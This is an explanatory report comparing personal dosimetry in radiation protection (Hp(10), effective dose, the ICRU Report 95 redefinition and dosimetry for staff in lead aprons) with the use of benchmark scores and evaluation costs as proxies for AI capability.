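# Cheap Proxies for Hard-to-Measure Quantities: Hp(10) in Radiation Protection and Test Scores for AI Capability

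## What is measured and what people want to know

Radiographers, nurses who assist at X-ray procedures, and maintenance crews at nuclear power stations wear a dosimeter, a small badge on the chest or belt that records the ionising radiation reaching it. Every month or quarter a laboratory reads the badge and reports a number in millisieverts (mSv), which the employer compares with a legal limit, 50 mSv a year in the United States. The limit exists mainly because radiation can cause cancer years after exposure. A worker whose badge shows 5 mSv for the year may want to know what that means for her own chance of cancer.

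The badge reading, a quantity called personal dose equivalent or Hp(10), is used to estimate effective dose, a weighted sum of the doses to the body's organs. Effective dose is then used to estimate risk. Nobody can measure effective dose directly or observe one person's risk at all, so each step replaces the quantity of interest (the target quantity) with one that is easier to obtain (a proxy, or surrogate).

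People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They want to know whether a system can carry out a long piece of real work or help someone do serious harm, but they usually have a test score instead. In both fields, people need to know when the proxy tracks its target and, when it doesn't, whether it is too high or too low.

This report compares methods of measurement in radiation protection and AI. Writing on AI governance often compares AI with nuclear technology, but usually in terms of arms control or the safety of power plants. The radiation scientists and AI researchers whose work this report draws on each discuss only their own field.

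### Absorbed, equivalent and effective dose

The definitions come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity created by the 1928 International Congress of Radiology. Its recommendations are only advisory, but virtually all national radiation rules build on them. The latest general set dates from 2007.

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), one joule per kilogram. For protection purposes, ICRP averages absorbed dose over a whole organ. A gray of one kind of radiation can do more biological damage than a gray of another, so ICRP multiplies this average by a radiation weighting factor. The factor is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. For neutrons it depends on their energy and peaks at about 21 near one megaelectronvolt. The product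 is the equivalent dose to that organ, in sieverts (Sv).

Organs differ too in how much harm a given equivalent dose is likely to cause. Effective dose, E, takes account of this by weighting each one:

E = Σ_T w_T × H_T

Here H_T is the equivalent dose to tissue T, and w_T is the tissue weighting factor, the share of the total risk that ICRP assigns to that tissue. The sum runs over all the tissues in ICRP's 2007 list:

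| Weighting factor | Tissues that carry it | Sum for the row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Lung, breast, stomach, colon, red bone marrow, remainder | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | Gonads (ovaries or testes) | 0.08 |
| 0.04 | Thyroid, liver, bladder, oesophagus | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | Skin, brain, bone surface, salivary glands | 0.04 |
| | All tissues together | 1.00 |

The "remainder" is the average dose to 13 further organs, among them the heart, kidneys and pancreas.

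Because the factors add up to 1, a person whose organs all receive 10 mSv has an effective dose of 10 mSv. If only the lungs receive 10 mSv, the effective dose is 1.2 mSv, the same as if only the thyroid receives 30 mSv. This weighting makes effective dose useful to a regulator. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) explains that it allows all exposures, from sources outside the body and from radioactive material inside it, to be added into a single sum. The sum does not show how much each organ received.

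The weights are also judgements, and they change. ICRP lowered the weight for the gonads from 0.20 in 1990 to 0.08 in 2007, after new evidence led it to cut its estimate of heritable risk by a factor of six to eight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still bases its rules largely on ICRP's 1977 recommendations. Two workers with identical organ doses can therefore have different calculated effective doses, depending on the country and the year.

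### Why a badge cannot record effective dose

Measuring effective dose in a living worker would require detectors in more than twenty organs. Even those would not be enough, because ICRP defines the quantity for a Reference Person, the average of a Reference Male and a Reference Female. Each is a computer model that physicists built from medical scans and adjusted to standard organ masses. Physicists simulate a radiation field around the two models, calculate the dose to each organ, average the sexes and apply the weights. Such simulations also yield conversion coefficients, which turn a measured property of a radiation field into a dose. The effective dose therefore depends on the conditions of the exposure but not on the build, age or sex of the exposed person.

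For everyday monitoring, a second body, the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), has defined operational quantities, which are measurable quantities that laboratories can calibrate instruments to. The relevant one for a badge is Hp(10), the dose equivalent in soft tissue 10 mm below a given point on the body, normally where the badge sits. (Dose equivalent is defined at a point in tissue, unlike equivalent dose, which is an average over an organ.) A shallower version, Hp(0.07), is used for the skin, hands and feet. Neither covers radioactive material that a worker has inhaled or swallowed. For that, laboratories scan the body or test urine to estimate the intake, then calculate the dose from it.

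ICRP intends the operational quantities to be conservative under most conditions, meaning more likely too high than too low. It accepts Hp(10) as a sufficiently precise value for effective dose when certain conditions are met, including uniform exposure of the whole body. At this step, whether the proxy works depends on physics and geometry, so one can calculate Hp(10) and effective dose for a given radiation field and badge position and compare them.

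### From effective dose to risk

The second step is less secure. It assumes the linear no-threshold model, in which, below about 100 mSv, any added dose raises the probability of cancer or heritable disease in proportion, however small the dose. For adult workers, ICRP puts the total risk at 4.2% per sievert, adjusted for how often the diseases kill and how much they impair life. The worker with 5 mSv on her badge therefore has an estimated adjusted risk of about 2 in 10,000. For comparison, about 20% of the US population can expect to die of a solid cancer in any case.

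That answer applies to a population and only loosely to her. ICRP reserves its coefficients for whole populations because risk varies with sex and age at exposure. Harrison and colleagues describe effective dose only as "an approximate indicator of possible risk". To best estimate one person's risk, they would apply risk factors for that person's age, sex and population to the organ doses.

ICRP drew the coefficients largely from the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, whom researchers had followed for more than 40 years, and then halved the cancer risk to allow for low doses and slow delivery. ICRP calls the factor of two a broad judgement. A committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5 instead, which would make the risk at low doses a third higher.

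Whether risk stays proportional to dose at low doses is disputed, and critics think the model overstates the danger. In the United States, an executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the model. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, a 2025 paper from Idaho National Laboratory concluded that studies show no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when the dose is received slowly. But *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*, from a long-running study of nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reports that the death rate from solid cancers rises by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%), or about 5% at 100 milligrays if the relationship is linear. The review *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* cites a 2018 tally of the main low-dose studies, in which 38%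 gave the model strong or moderate support, 31% gave it weak to moderate support, 17% gave it none, and the rest were inconclusive.

NRC (2026) responded to the order on July 1 with a proposed rule. It would abolish the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep a linear relation between dose and risk because, NRC says, no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative" exists. More data may not settle the matter soon. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports the commission's estimate that 1 mSv a year raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Receiving that dose for 70 years, at a risk of 5% per sievert, gives the same increase. A difference that small is hard to detect among the effects of smoking, diet and general health. If the critics are right, effective dose overstates risk at low doses,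 which is an error on the safe side. If the response were steeper than linear, effective dose would understate the risk, though the review describes such a response as doubtful for radiation, given what is known about how cells repair themselves.

### Test scores, capability and risk

In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a badge reading is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The older kind of benchmark is a list of questions with known answers. MMLU, for instance, has about 14,000 questions on subjects from law to physics. In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools to work through many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix bugs in real software projects. In OpenAI's PaperBench, it has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and graders check its work against 8,316 criteria.

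A score on such a test always depends on both the model and elicitation, the prompting, tools and computing effort that the evaluator uses to bring out what the model can do. Much of elicitation happens in the scaffold, the surrounding program that lets a model act step by step. Weak elicitation gives a score below what the model could reach, while a single lucky run gives a score that is too high. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed consistently over eight runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

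Uplift studies come closer to what people want to know because they test directly how using an AI system changes people's performance. Researchers have some participants work with the system and others without it, then compare how well the two groups do at a task such as writing software or carrying out a laboratory procedure. These studies require recruiting and supervising participants, and they take weeks or months, so a newer model may be out before they finish.

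Training compute, the total amount of computation used to train a model, is among the easiest proxies to estimate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and some laws apply extra rules to models above a compute threshold. Benchmark scores rise with training compute along an S-shaped curve, according to earlier findings that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) builds on.

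AI assessment involves a similar chain, from training compute to test score, from score to capability, and from capability to risk. Better data or algorithms can make a model perform better than its training compute would suggest. A model that does well on clearly defined test questions may do worse in an office, where instructions are vague and there is no answer key. Risk also depends on who has access to the model, what they intend and which safeguards are in place, none of which are properties of the model itself.

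Anyone who has the organ doses can calculate effective dose from a formula, but "capability" has no agreed formula, and no accepted coefficient converts a level of capability into expected harm. An AI evaluator who wants to check a proxy has to find a better measurement to compare it with, and better measurements are expensive.

### What evaluation costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, across nine models and nine benchmarks. That paid for one run of each combination. Hugging Face puts the cost of eight runs each, enough for a credible statement about reliability, at about $320,000. Its figures for single evaluations, as of April 2026, show how widely prices range:

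| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One commercial language model, 42 sets of test questions | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent, 50 software faults | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, tasks for a general assistant | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

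Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% at a cost of $2,828, while another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

Gundlach and colleagues combined test results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year. But evaluators mostly need to test the newest models, and the cost of running those rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A speaker in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

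These sums are modest for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training one model. They are much harder to afford for universities, journalists and public institutes, the groups best placed to check a company's results from outside.

Evaluators have tried to shorten the tests, and this works very well for lists of questions. Hugging Face reports that 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items are enough to estimate the full score with an error of about 2%, and that researchers preserved nearly the whole HELM ranking with a hundredth or less of the computation. For agentic benchmarks, the best method reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. No general method exists for tests that involve training new models. The savings are largest on the tests that least resemble real work, so evaluators with small budgets will tend to use those.

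## Calculations of how closely Hp(10) follows effective dose

An employer who copies a badge reading into a worker's dose record treats Hp(10) as effective dose. ICRP accepts this if the worker wears the badge at a position representative of her exposure, the doses are low, and it is reasonable to assume uniform exposure of the whole body. ICRP gives no figure for "low", but considers a routine reading precise enough, particularly when it is below the dose limits.

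An employer can decide where workers wear their badges and can see from the reading whether the dose was low. It is harder to check whether the exposure was uniform, because a reading from one point on the body doesn't show the dose anywhere else. A nurse in a lead apron is clearly not exposed uniformly, but in less obvious cases an employer who issues one badge per worker has to assume uniform exposure.

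### What goes into the dose record

To the badge reading, ICRP adds the dose from radioactive material inside the body:

E ≈ Hp(10) + E(50)

E(50) is the committed effective dose, meaning all the dose that this material will deliver in the 50 years after the intake. To calculate it, laboratories multiply the amount of each radioactive substance taken in by a coefficient for that substance and route, then add up the products:

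E(50) = Σ_j e_j,inh × I_j,inh + Σ_j e_j,ing × I_j,ing

Here I is the intake of substance j in becquerels, by inhalation or by ingestion, and e is the dose per becquerel for that substance and route. The dose over the full 50 years counts towards the year of the intake. A worker with 3 mSv on her badge and a committed dose of 2 mSv has 5 mSv on her record for the year, even if she receives part of the 2 mSv decades later.

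The formula does not cover material that enters through a wound, and radon may need its own assessment. If weakly penetrating radiation makes up much of the exposure, the total must also include the dose to the skin. When a regulator compares the total with a limit, ICRP treats it as a single value with no uncertainty. This is a convention for applying limits and isn't evidence that the total is accurate.

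ICRP also rules out several uses of effective dose that would be unsuitable even if the badge measured it perfectly. It recommends against using effective dose in epidemiology and in detailed investigations of one person's past exposure, since both need the doses to particular organs. Effective dose is also the wrong quantity for tissue reactions, the direct damage that high doses do to tissue such as the skin. ICRP considers absorbed dose most suitable for limits meant to prevent these reactions. For patients, effective dose can help compare scanning procedures or hospitals, but ICRP calls its interpretation "very problematic" when X-rays reach only part of the body. After an accident that takes a worker far over the limit, effective dose can serve as a first approximation until someone calculates the organ doses.

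### Why one point can be enough

Uniformity matters because the weights add up to 1. If every organ receives the same equivalent dose H, then

E = Σ_T w_T × H = H × Σ_T w_T = H

In a uniform exposure, effective dose doesn't depend on the tissue weights, so it is the same whether the breast has a weight of 0.05 or 0.12, and whether a country uses the weights of 1977 or 2007. For X-rays and gamma rays, whose radiation weighting factor is 1, the dose at a point 10 mm deep is also H, so Hp(10) equals effective dose exactly.

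The same property gives the size of the error when organ doses differ:

E − Hp(10) = Σ_T w_T × (H_T − Hp(10))

The error in using Hp(10) to estimate effective dose is a weighted average of the differences between each organ's dose and the dose at the badge. Hp(10) is too high if the organs with most of the weight receive a lower dose than the badge, and too low if they receive a higher one. Differences in opposite directions cancel, so Hp(10) can equal effective dose even if the exposure isn't perfectly uniform. For example, if organs with half the total weight receive 8 mSv and the rest receive 12 mSv, a badge reading of 10 mSv is exactly right.

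A source outside the body never irradiates it uniformly. Even a broad beam that falls evenly on a person from head to foot weakens as it passes through the body, so organs at different depths receive different doses. These doses are nearly equal only if the radiation is penetrating enough, which depends mainly on its energy.

### How physicists calculate the two quantities

Physicists calculate organ doses with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer program sends simulated photons, the particles of X-rays and gamma rays, one at a time into a model of the body. It uses random numbers to determine where each photon collides, how it scatters and how much energy it deposits. After many photons, the program calculates an organ's average dose from the energy deposited there.

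Petoussi-Henss, Bolch and colleagues (2010) prepared ICRP's reference values for effective dose in *Conversion Coefficients for Radiological Protection Quantities for External Radiation Exposures*. They simulated exposures of ICRP's male and female body models to broad parallel beams from the front, back, left and right, to radiation from all angles around the body's long axis, and to radiation arriving equally from every direction. For photons, they covered energies from 10 kiloelectronvolts (keV) to 10 gigaelectronvolts. As a check, separate groups simulated the same exposures with different programs. The team then averaged and smoothed the results, which ICRP now treats as exact by convention.

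Each result is a conversion coefficient. For photons, this is often the effective dose per unit of air kerma, which is the energy photons transfer to electrons per kilogram of air, measured in grays. A real beam contains photons of many energies, so its coefficient is an average weighted by each energy's share of the air kerma.

The coefficients for Hp(10) come from a much simpler model, a flat slab of simulated soft tissue. Physicists calculate the dose 10 mm below the centre of its front face. Laboratories calibrate badges in a similar arrangement. They measure the air kerma at a point in a reference beam and multiply it by the coefficient to get the true Hp(10) there. Then they place the badge at that point on a slab, irradiate it and compare its reading with the true value. A badge that passes this test at many energies measures Hp(10) well, but the test doesn't show whether Hp(10) is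 close to effective dose. Checking that requires comparing the slab with the body models.

### Errors that depend on energy

ICRU finds that the present operational quantities estimate effective dose acceptably for photons between 70 keV and 3 megaelectronvolts (MeV), but significantly overestimate it at lower energies and significantly underestimate it at higher ones.

At low energies the cause is depth. Photons of 20 or 30 keV give up much of their energy in the first few centimetres of tissue. A point 10 mm deep lies inside that layer, while the colon and most of the bone marrow lie behind it. For radiation from the front, Otto (2018), in *Response of Photon Dosimeters and Survey Instruments to New Operational Quantities*, puts the overestimate below 40 keV at up to a factor of five. (Thomas Otto is a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and has presented ICRU's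 proposals for reform on its behalf. Much of the published comparison is his work, though critics of the reform accept the physics.)

Coefficients for eight standard X-ray beams show how the error shrinks as energy rises. *A dosimetry innovation using hybrid pixel detectors in interventional theatres* (Genetay, Otto and colleagues, 2026) lists an old and a new coefficient for each beam. The old coefficients are for H*(10), the quantity that survey meters display, which is the dose 10 mm deep in a sphere of simulated tissue. For radiation from the front, H*(10) is close to Hp(10). For these beams, the new coefficients give the effective dose in a person facing the source.

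Take an air kerma of 1 milligray from an X-ray tube at 50 kilovolts (kV), with light filtering. The old coefficient is 1.01 Sv/Gy, which gives 1.01 mSv. The new one is 0.42 Sv/Gy, which gives 0.42 mSv. The old quantity is too high by a factor of 2.4. Now take the same air kerma at 120 kV, with heavy filtering that removes the weaker photons. The old coefficient of 1.70 gives 1.70 mSv and the new one of 1.37 gives 1.37 mSv, so the overestimate is only 24%. The table shows all eight beams at 1 milligray, with average photon energies from Otto (2019), in *Conversion Coefficients from Kerma to Ambient Dose and Personal Dose*:

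| Tube voltage and filtering | Average photon energy | Old quantity | Effective dose from the front | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kV, light | 32 keV | 1.01 mSv | 0.42 mSv | 2.4 |
| 70 kV, light | 39 keV | 1.16 mSv | 0.61 mSv | 1.9 |
| 90 kV, light | 46 keV | 1.26 mSv | 0.78 mSv | 1.6 |
| 120 kV, light | 54 keV | 1.36 mSv | 0.96 mSv | 1.4 |
| 50 kV, heavy | 39 keV | 1.37 mSv | 0.72 mSv | 1.9 |
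| 70 kV, heavy | 52 keV | 1.63 mSv | 1.12 mSv | 1.5 |
| 90 kV, heavy | 63 keV | 1.70 mSv | 1.30 mSv | 1.3 |
| 120 kV, heavy | 77 keV | 1.70 mSv | 1.37 mSv | 1.2 |

Genetay and colleagues describe the overestimate in medical X-ray fields as roughly a factor of two. That is about right for the softer beams in their table but too high for the harder ones. The second decimal place in the table is not very reliable, because Otto had already calculated new coefficients for the lightly filtered beams in 2019 that were up to 12% lower, which would make the overestimates larger. The table also covers direct beams, whereas staff at X-ray procedures mostly receive radiation scattered off the patient, which has a different mix of energies.

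For other fields, Otto's (2021) lecture on the reform, *ICRU Report 95*, gives ratios of effective dose to Hp(10) when radiation arrives from the front. The ratio is about 0.86 for gamma rays of the energies that radioactive materials typically emit, and about 0.2 for low-energy X-rays scattered back from a patient. If the worker whose badge shows 5 mSv for the year was exposed to gamma rays from radioactive material, her effective dose was about 4.3 mSv. It was about 2.1 mSv if she was exposed to the softest beam in the table, and could be as little as 1 mSv if she was exposed to low-energy scattered X-rays. A badge that records only a total cannot by itself distinguish these cases.

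Above 3 MeV, the sign of the error depends on how physicists calculate Hp(10). The published coefficients use the kerma approximation, which assumes that energy stays where a photon first transfers it to an electron. Under this approximation, Hp(10) overestimates effective dose. But electrons set free by these photons can travel more than 10 mm, so the dose is still increasing with depth at 10 mm. Otto shows that when physicists also simulate the electrons' paths, Hp(10) underestimates effective dose, an error on the unsafe side. X-ray tubes and most radioactive materials emit few photons above 3 MeV, so this error matters mainly around particle accelerators.

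The results for other radiation are fairly good. Petoussi-Henss and colleagues found that H*(10) either overestimates effective dose from neutrons or comes reasonably close up to about 40 MeV, and that it is a reasonable estimate for electrons up to 10 MeV. They also judged it reasonable for photons, provided that the dose from secondary electrons had built up fully. Ten years later, ICRU judged it more harshly for photons. The judgments differ partly because they depend on what the quantity is used for. Someone who only wants to keep workers below a limit can accept an estimate that is double the true value.

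Overestimating doses is safe for checking a limit, but it can lead epidemiologists to underestimate the risk on which the limit is based. If hospital staff received half the dose their badges recorded, an epidemiologist who took the readings at face value would attribute their cancers to twice the real dose, and so estimate half the true risk per sievert. Genetay and colleagues point out that epidemiologists have to convert badge readings to organ doses using assumptions about the energy spectrum.

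### Errors that depend on direction

Effective dose also depends on which way a person faces. From Otto's 2019 tables one can read off the effective dose for 1 milligray of air kerma, in millisieverts:

| Average photon energy | From the front | From the side | From behind | Equally from all directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 keV | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.0064 | 0.022 |
| 65 keV | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
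| 662 keV (caesium-137) | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

For caesium gamma rays, the highest value is about one and a half times the lowest. At 16 keV, it is almost ten times the lowest, because these photons barely get past the body's surface, and the breasts, which are weighted heavily in effective dose, are at the front.

H*(10) is designed not to depend on the direction the radiation comes from. In the heavily filtered 120 kV beam, it is 1.70 mSv whichever way the person faces. Her effective dose is 1.37 mSv if she faces the tube, 0.91 mSv if she has her back to it and 0.60 mSv if she stands sideways. H*(10) therefore errs on the side of safety, overestimating her effective dose by 24% when she faces the tube and by a factor of 2.8 when she stands sideways.

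The body can shield a badge worn on the chest. When radiation comes from behind, the trunk absorbs part of it before it reaches the badge, while organs near the back receive more than the badge does. Hp(10) at the chest can then fall below effective dose. The badge therefore has to be worn in a representative position. For a worker who moves among many sources and turns all sides to them over a month, the errors partly average out, but someone who always stands with her back to one source needs the badge on her back.

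### Redefining the badge quantity

In Report 95, published jointly with ICRP in 2020, ICRU recommends no longer using the 10 mm point. The new quantity for badges is personal dose, written Hp without the "(10)". It is the air kerma, or the number of particles per unit area, multiplied by a coefficient for effective dose, calculated in ICRP's body models for each direction. For radiation from the front, personal dose equals effective dose by definition. Survey meters would display ambient dose, H*, which is conservative because it uses the highest effective dose from any of the standard directions at each energy. ICRU also supplies coefficients for protons, muons, pions and helium ions, which the old tables did not include.

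Most readings would fall, but not all. In the proton accelerator simulations in Otto's lecture, ambient dose exceeds H*(10) once the beam reaches 1 GeV. Ambient dose is also higher for photons below 10 keV, because the skin contributes to effective dose and absorbs photons that never reach a depth of 10 mm.

The reform corrects the error caused by the radiation's energy, but it still requires uniform exposure, since the new coefficients also describe broad beams that cover the whole body. If a worker's badge is in the beam but most of her body is behind a wall, the reading will be wrong under either definition.

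*Recent radiological studies at NSLS-II using the Monte Carlo code FLUKA* (2026) raises a more basic objection to ambient dose. NSLS-II is a synchrotron in New York State that produces intense X-rays. The paper calls ambient dose "not measurable but rather computable", because one has to measure the radiation field and then apply the coefficients, and it favors H*(10) for everyday work. In practice, the two quantities differ less in this respect than the paper suggests. No survey meter contains a sphere of tissue with a probe 10 mm inside it. Manufacturers adjust a detector until its response at each energy resembles the curve for H*(10), and they could adjust it to another curve.

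The adjustment this would require depends on the instrument. Otto took published response curves for six devices and multiplied each value by the ratio of the old coefficient to the new one. A Geiger counter and an ionisation chamber, both hardly sensitive below 50 keV, needed only a new calibration factor. All three personal badges read too high below 50 keV because their designers had matched them closely to Hp(10). Such badges would need different filters in the holder or, if they contain several detectors, a different formula for combining the signals.

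### The German objections

The strongest published reservations about the new definition come from Germany, where the environment ministry and the Federal Office for Radiation Protection held a workshop in November 2024. Birschwilks, Azimzadeh and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Fit for purpose*. They accept that the new definition would correct the overestimate at low energies and the underestimate at high ones, but they doubt that this benefit outweighs the drawbacks of changing.

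Services that issue badges have spent decades refining them, and many types would need redesign or replacement. Some would need extra detectors, and accuracy standards might have to be loosened. Birschwilks and colleagues expect that poorer countries might keep the old system, which would make it harder to compare doses or transfer records when workers cross borders. They also question what the extra precision would add, given the large uncertainties in personal dosimetry. This argument is strongest for the nuclear industry, where gamma rays from radioactive materials dominate. The new readings there would be only about 14% lower, so workers would gain little from the expense.

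The change would be large in hospitals, where readings from low-energy X-rays would fall by about half. The German objection there is that staff might mistake the lower readings for safer work and use less shielding, which would raise their real doses. Birschwilks and colleagues expect this but cite no case in which it has happened. It is plausible, particularly if a hospital forgets to lower its investigation level, the reading at which it looks into a worker's exposure. Birschwilks and colleagues propose more training. A hospital could also report both quantities for a few years, though this would cause some confusion.

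A cheaper, partial remedy is to correct the readings from existing badges. ICRP allows an assessor to adjust an estimate of effective dose for characteristics of the radiation field, such as its direction, if the assessor states the departure from the standard values. A hospital that knew the spectrum at the position of the badge could divide the reading by a factor like those in the first table, but few hospitals know the spectrum.

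### What happens when the weights change

The last German objection concerns stability. Hp(10) does not depend on tissue weights, so badge and survey meter readings stayed the same when ICRP changed the weights in 2007. According to Otto (2025), in *Sensitivity of effective dose to changes in tissue weighting factors*, practitioners hardly noticed the change. Personal dose includes the weights, so if ICRP changes them again in its next general recommendations, which it expects to issue around the start of the 2030s, the definition that badges have to match will also change.

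Otto calculated how much this would matter. He took the 15 weights one at a time, doubled each or set it to zero, rescaled the others so that the sum stayed at 1, and recalculated effective dose across the whole range of energies. Simple algebra shows what to expect. If the tissue has weight w and receives a dose H_T, doubling its weight changes effective dose by the fraction

w / (1 − w) × (H_T / E − 1)

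Setting the weight to zero produces an equal change in the opposite direction. If the organ's dose equals the effective dose, the bracket is zero and the weight makes no difference. This is true of every organ in the uniform exposure derived earlier, so the weights matter only to the extent that organ doses differ.

For photons from the front above 50 keV, Otto found that effective dose changed by less than 5% for most tissues, and by more at high energies for the breast and bone marrow. For neutrons, most changes were below 4%, though doubling the weight given to the breast shifted effective dose by up to 15% near 1 MeV. Few badges follow their target curve that closely, so a manufacturer could start designing for the new quantity now.

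Below 50 keV, effective dose depends strongly on the tissue weights. Changing the weight of the breast moved it by up to 60%, and changing that of the skin moved it by up to 30%. Given their weights of 0.12 and 0.01, the formula implies that the breast receives more than five times the effective dose and the skin about 31 times. Together, the two tissues account for nearly all of the effective dose at these energies.

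Otto replies that effective dose is small at such energies, so a large relative change is still a small absolute one. This answers the concern for a worker who receives most of her dose from more penetrating radiation. But if a worker is exposed almost entirely to soft X-rays, her annual total changes by about the same large proportion, and Otto grants that such groups need special attention. These groups include some of the hospital staff for whom the reform is expected to improve accuracy most.

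He also considers it unrealistic that any weight will change by 100%, though the weight for the breast rose by 140% in 2007, from 0.05 to 0.12. But the same revision supports his main result, because it changed several weights at once and replaced the body models, and the coefficients for photons between 100 keV and 6 MeV still moved by only a few per cent. Birschwilks and colleagues describe larger changes under discussion, such as counting diseases of the heart and blood vessels, which would require a new target tissue. Even this should have only a modest effect for penetrating radiation, because a new tissue can shift the average only if its dose is far from the average.

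Otto proposes recalculating the coefficients once, together with ICRP's next recommendations, and then keeping them for about a generation, roughly the interval since the last set. The German authors are fairly close to Otto on this point, as they ask for a stable definition in those same recommendations.

### Recording the spectrum

A detector that stored the energy of every photon would avoid much of the problem, because users could compute any dose quantity from its data afterwards. Genetay and colleagues tested such a detector, a silicon chip called the Timepix4. It has 448 by 512 pixels, each 55 micrometres across, which register the energy and arrival time of the photons that strike them. Software groups neighbouring signals from the same photon, corrects for photons that passed through the silicon undetected, and builds a spectrum. It then multiplies the number of photons per unit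 area at each energy by the relevant coefficient and adds up the results. The team computed seven quantities from one measurement, including H*(10) and its proposed replacement.

At Lausanne University Hospital, they placed the chip in the eight X-ray beams of the first table and compared its readings with those of an ionisation chamber. Up to 70 kV, the two agreed within 5% for both the old and the new quantity. At 120 kV the chip was off by about 20%, partly because thin silicon misses many high-energy photons. It is unsuitable for photons above 150 keV, which include most gamma rays in a nuclear power station.

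The team tested only steady, direct beams that struck the chip head-on. The beams had energies like those in an operating theatre, but the radiation there is scattered and comes in pulses. The team also measured area quantities, not the dose to a person wearing the device. A spectrum alone doesn't show where the photons came from, so it corrects the error due to energy but not the error due to direction. However, if ICRP changes the weights in the 2030s, a laboratory could recalculate old doses from stored spectra. It couldn't do so from ordinary badge readings, because a total in millisieverts doesn't retain the necessary information.

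### Where adoption stands

ICRU asked for a "gradual and prudent period of adoption", and six years later Hp(10) is still the quantity in general use. In *Advancing Radiation Protection*, presented at a conference in Prague in June 2026, Hajek, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) described adoption as an upcoming decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency, where Hajek works, has drafted a technical document on the costs and gaps in knowledge, and plans workshops in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region.

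FLUKA, one of the main simulation programs, has used the new coefficients by default since 2023, although regulators have not yet adopted them. A user who doesn't notice the setting will get ambient dose in millisieverts, the same unit as H*(10), and may compare it with the reading of a meter that measures H*(10). *Recent radiological studies at NSLS-II using the Monte Carlo code FLUKA* therefore reports both quantities, in anticipation of the regulatory change.

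## Workplace measurements where exposure is uneven

Cardiologists and radiologists perform many operations through a thin tube in a blood vessel, guided by live X-ray images. The doctor stands about half a metre from the patient, whose body scatters part of the beam into the room. A lead apron protects her trunk but leaves her head, arms and lower legs uncovered. A typical apron lets through 0.5% to 5% of the radiation, according to ICRP's guidance on this work, *Occupational radiological protection in interventional procedures* (Ortiz Lopez, Dauer and colleagues, 2018). Organs behind the lead can therefore receive a dose 20 to 200 times lower than organs outside it. This is far from the uniform exposure ICRP requires to accept Hp(10) as effective dose.

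### A doctor in a lead apron

Suppose that in one month a doctor's thyroid, brain and salivary glands each receive 1 mSv. Her apron lets through 5%, so every other organ receives 0.05 mSv. The three exposed organs have weighting factors of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.06. Her effective dose is

E = 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.107 mSv

A badge on her collar, outside the apron, reads 1 mSv, which is about nine times too high. A badge under the apron reads 0.05 mSv, less than half the effective dose. (The example leaves out the separate overestimate that Hp(10) gives for low-energy X-rays.)

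She could wear only the collar badge and divide its reading by ten. This gives 0.10 mSv, which is close to her effective dose, but the right divisor depends on the apron. With an apron that let through only 0.5%, her effective dose would be 0.065 mSv and the right divisor would be 15. The badge under that apron would read 0.005 mSv, one-thirteenth of her effective dose. A better apron lowers her dose but makes the badge under it less accurate, because a larger share of the effective dose then comes from organs that the apron doesn't cover.

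Suppose she keeps the original apron and adds a thyroid shield, a lead band around the neck. Her effective dose falls to 0.069 mSv, but both badges read the same as before, since one is outside all the lead and the other was already under the apron. Interpreting the readings requires knowing what she was wearing. Any single measure of very unequal quantities has this problem, including a single overall score for an AI model with uneven abilities.

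*Assessment of the effective dose to personnel in interventional radiology* (Petrucci, 2008) reviews a Dutch study that measured doses at ten places on the bodies of staff in three hospitals. For operators without thyroid shields, the neck accounted for between 48% and 72% of effective dose. At one hospital, where the X-ray tube was under the table, the lower legs contributed another 26%, which the example does not include. A thyroid shield cut effective dose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, more than in the example.

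### Combining two badges

A doctor can also wear both badges and combine the readings. Some Japanese hospitals use this formula:

E ≈ 0.89 × inside + 0.11 × outside

For the example, it gives 0.155 mSv, which is 44% too high. The outside coefficient represents the organs that the apron leaves exposed. Their total weight in the example is 0.06, so a coefficient of 0.11 overestimates their contribution, which is the safer error.

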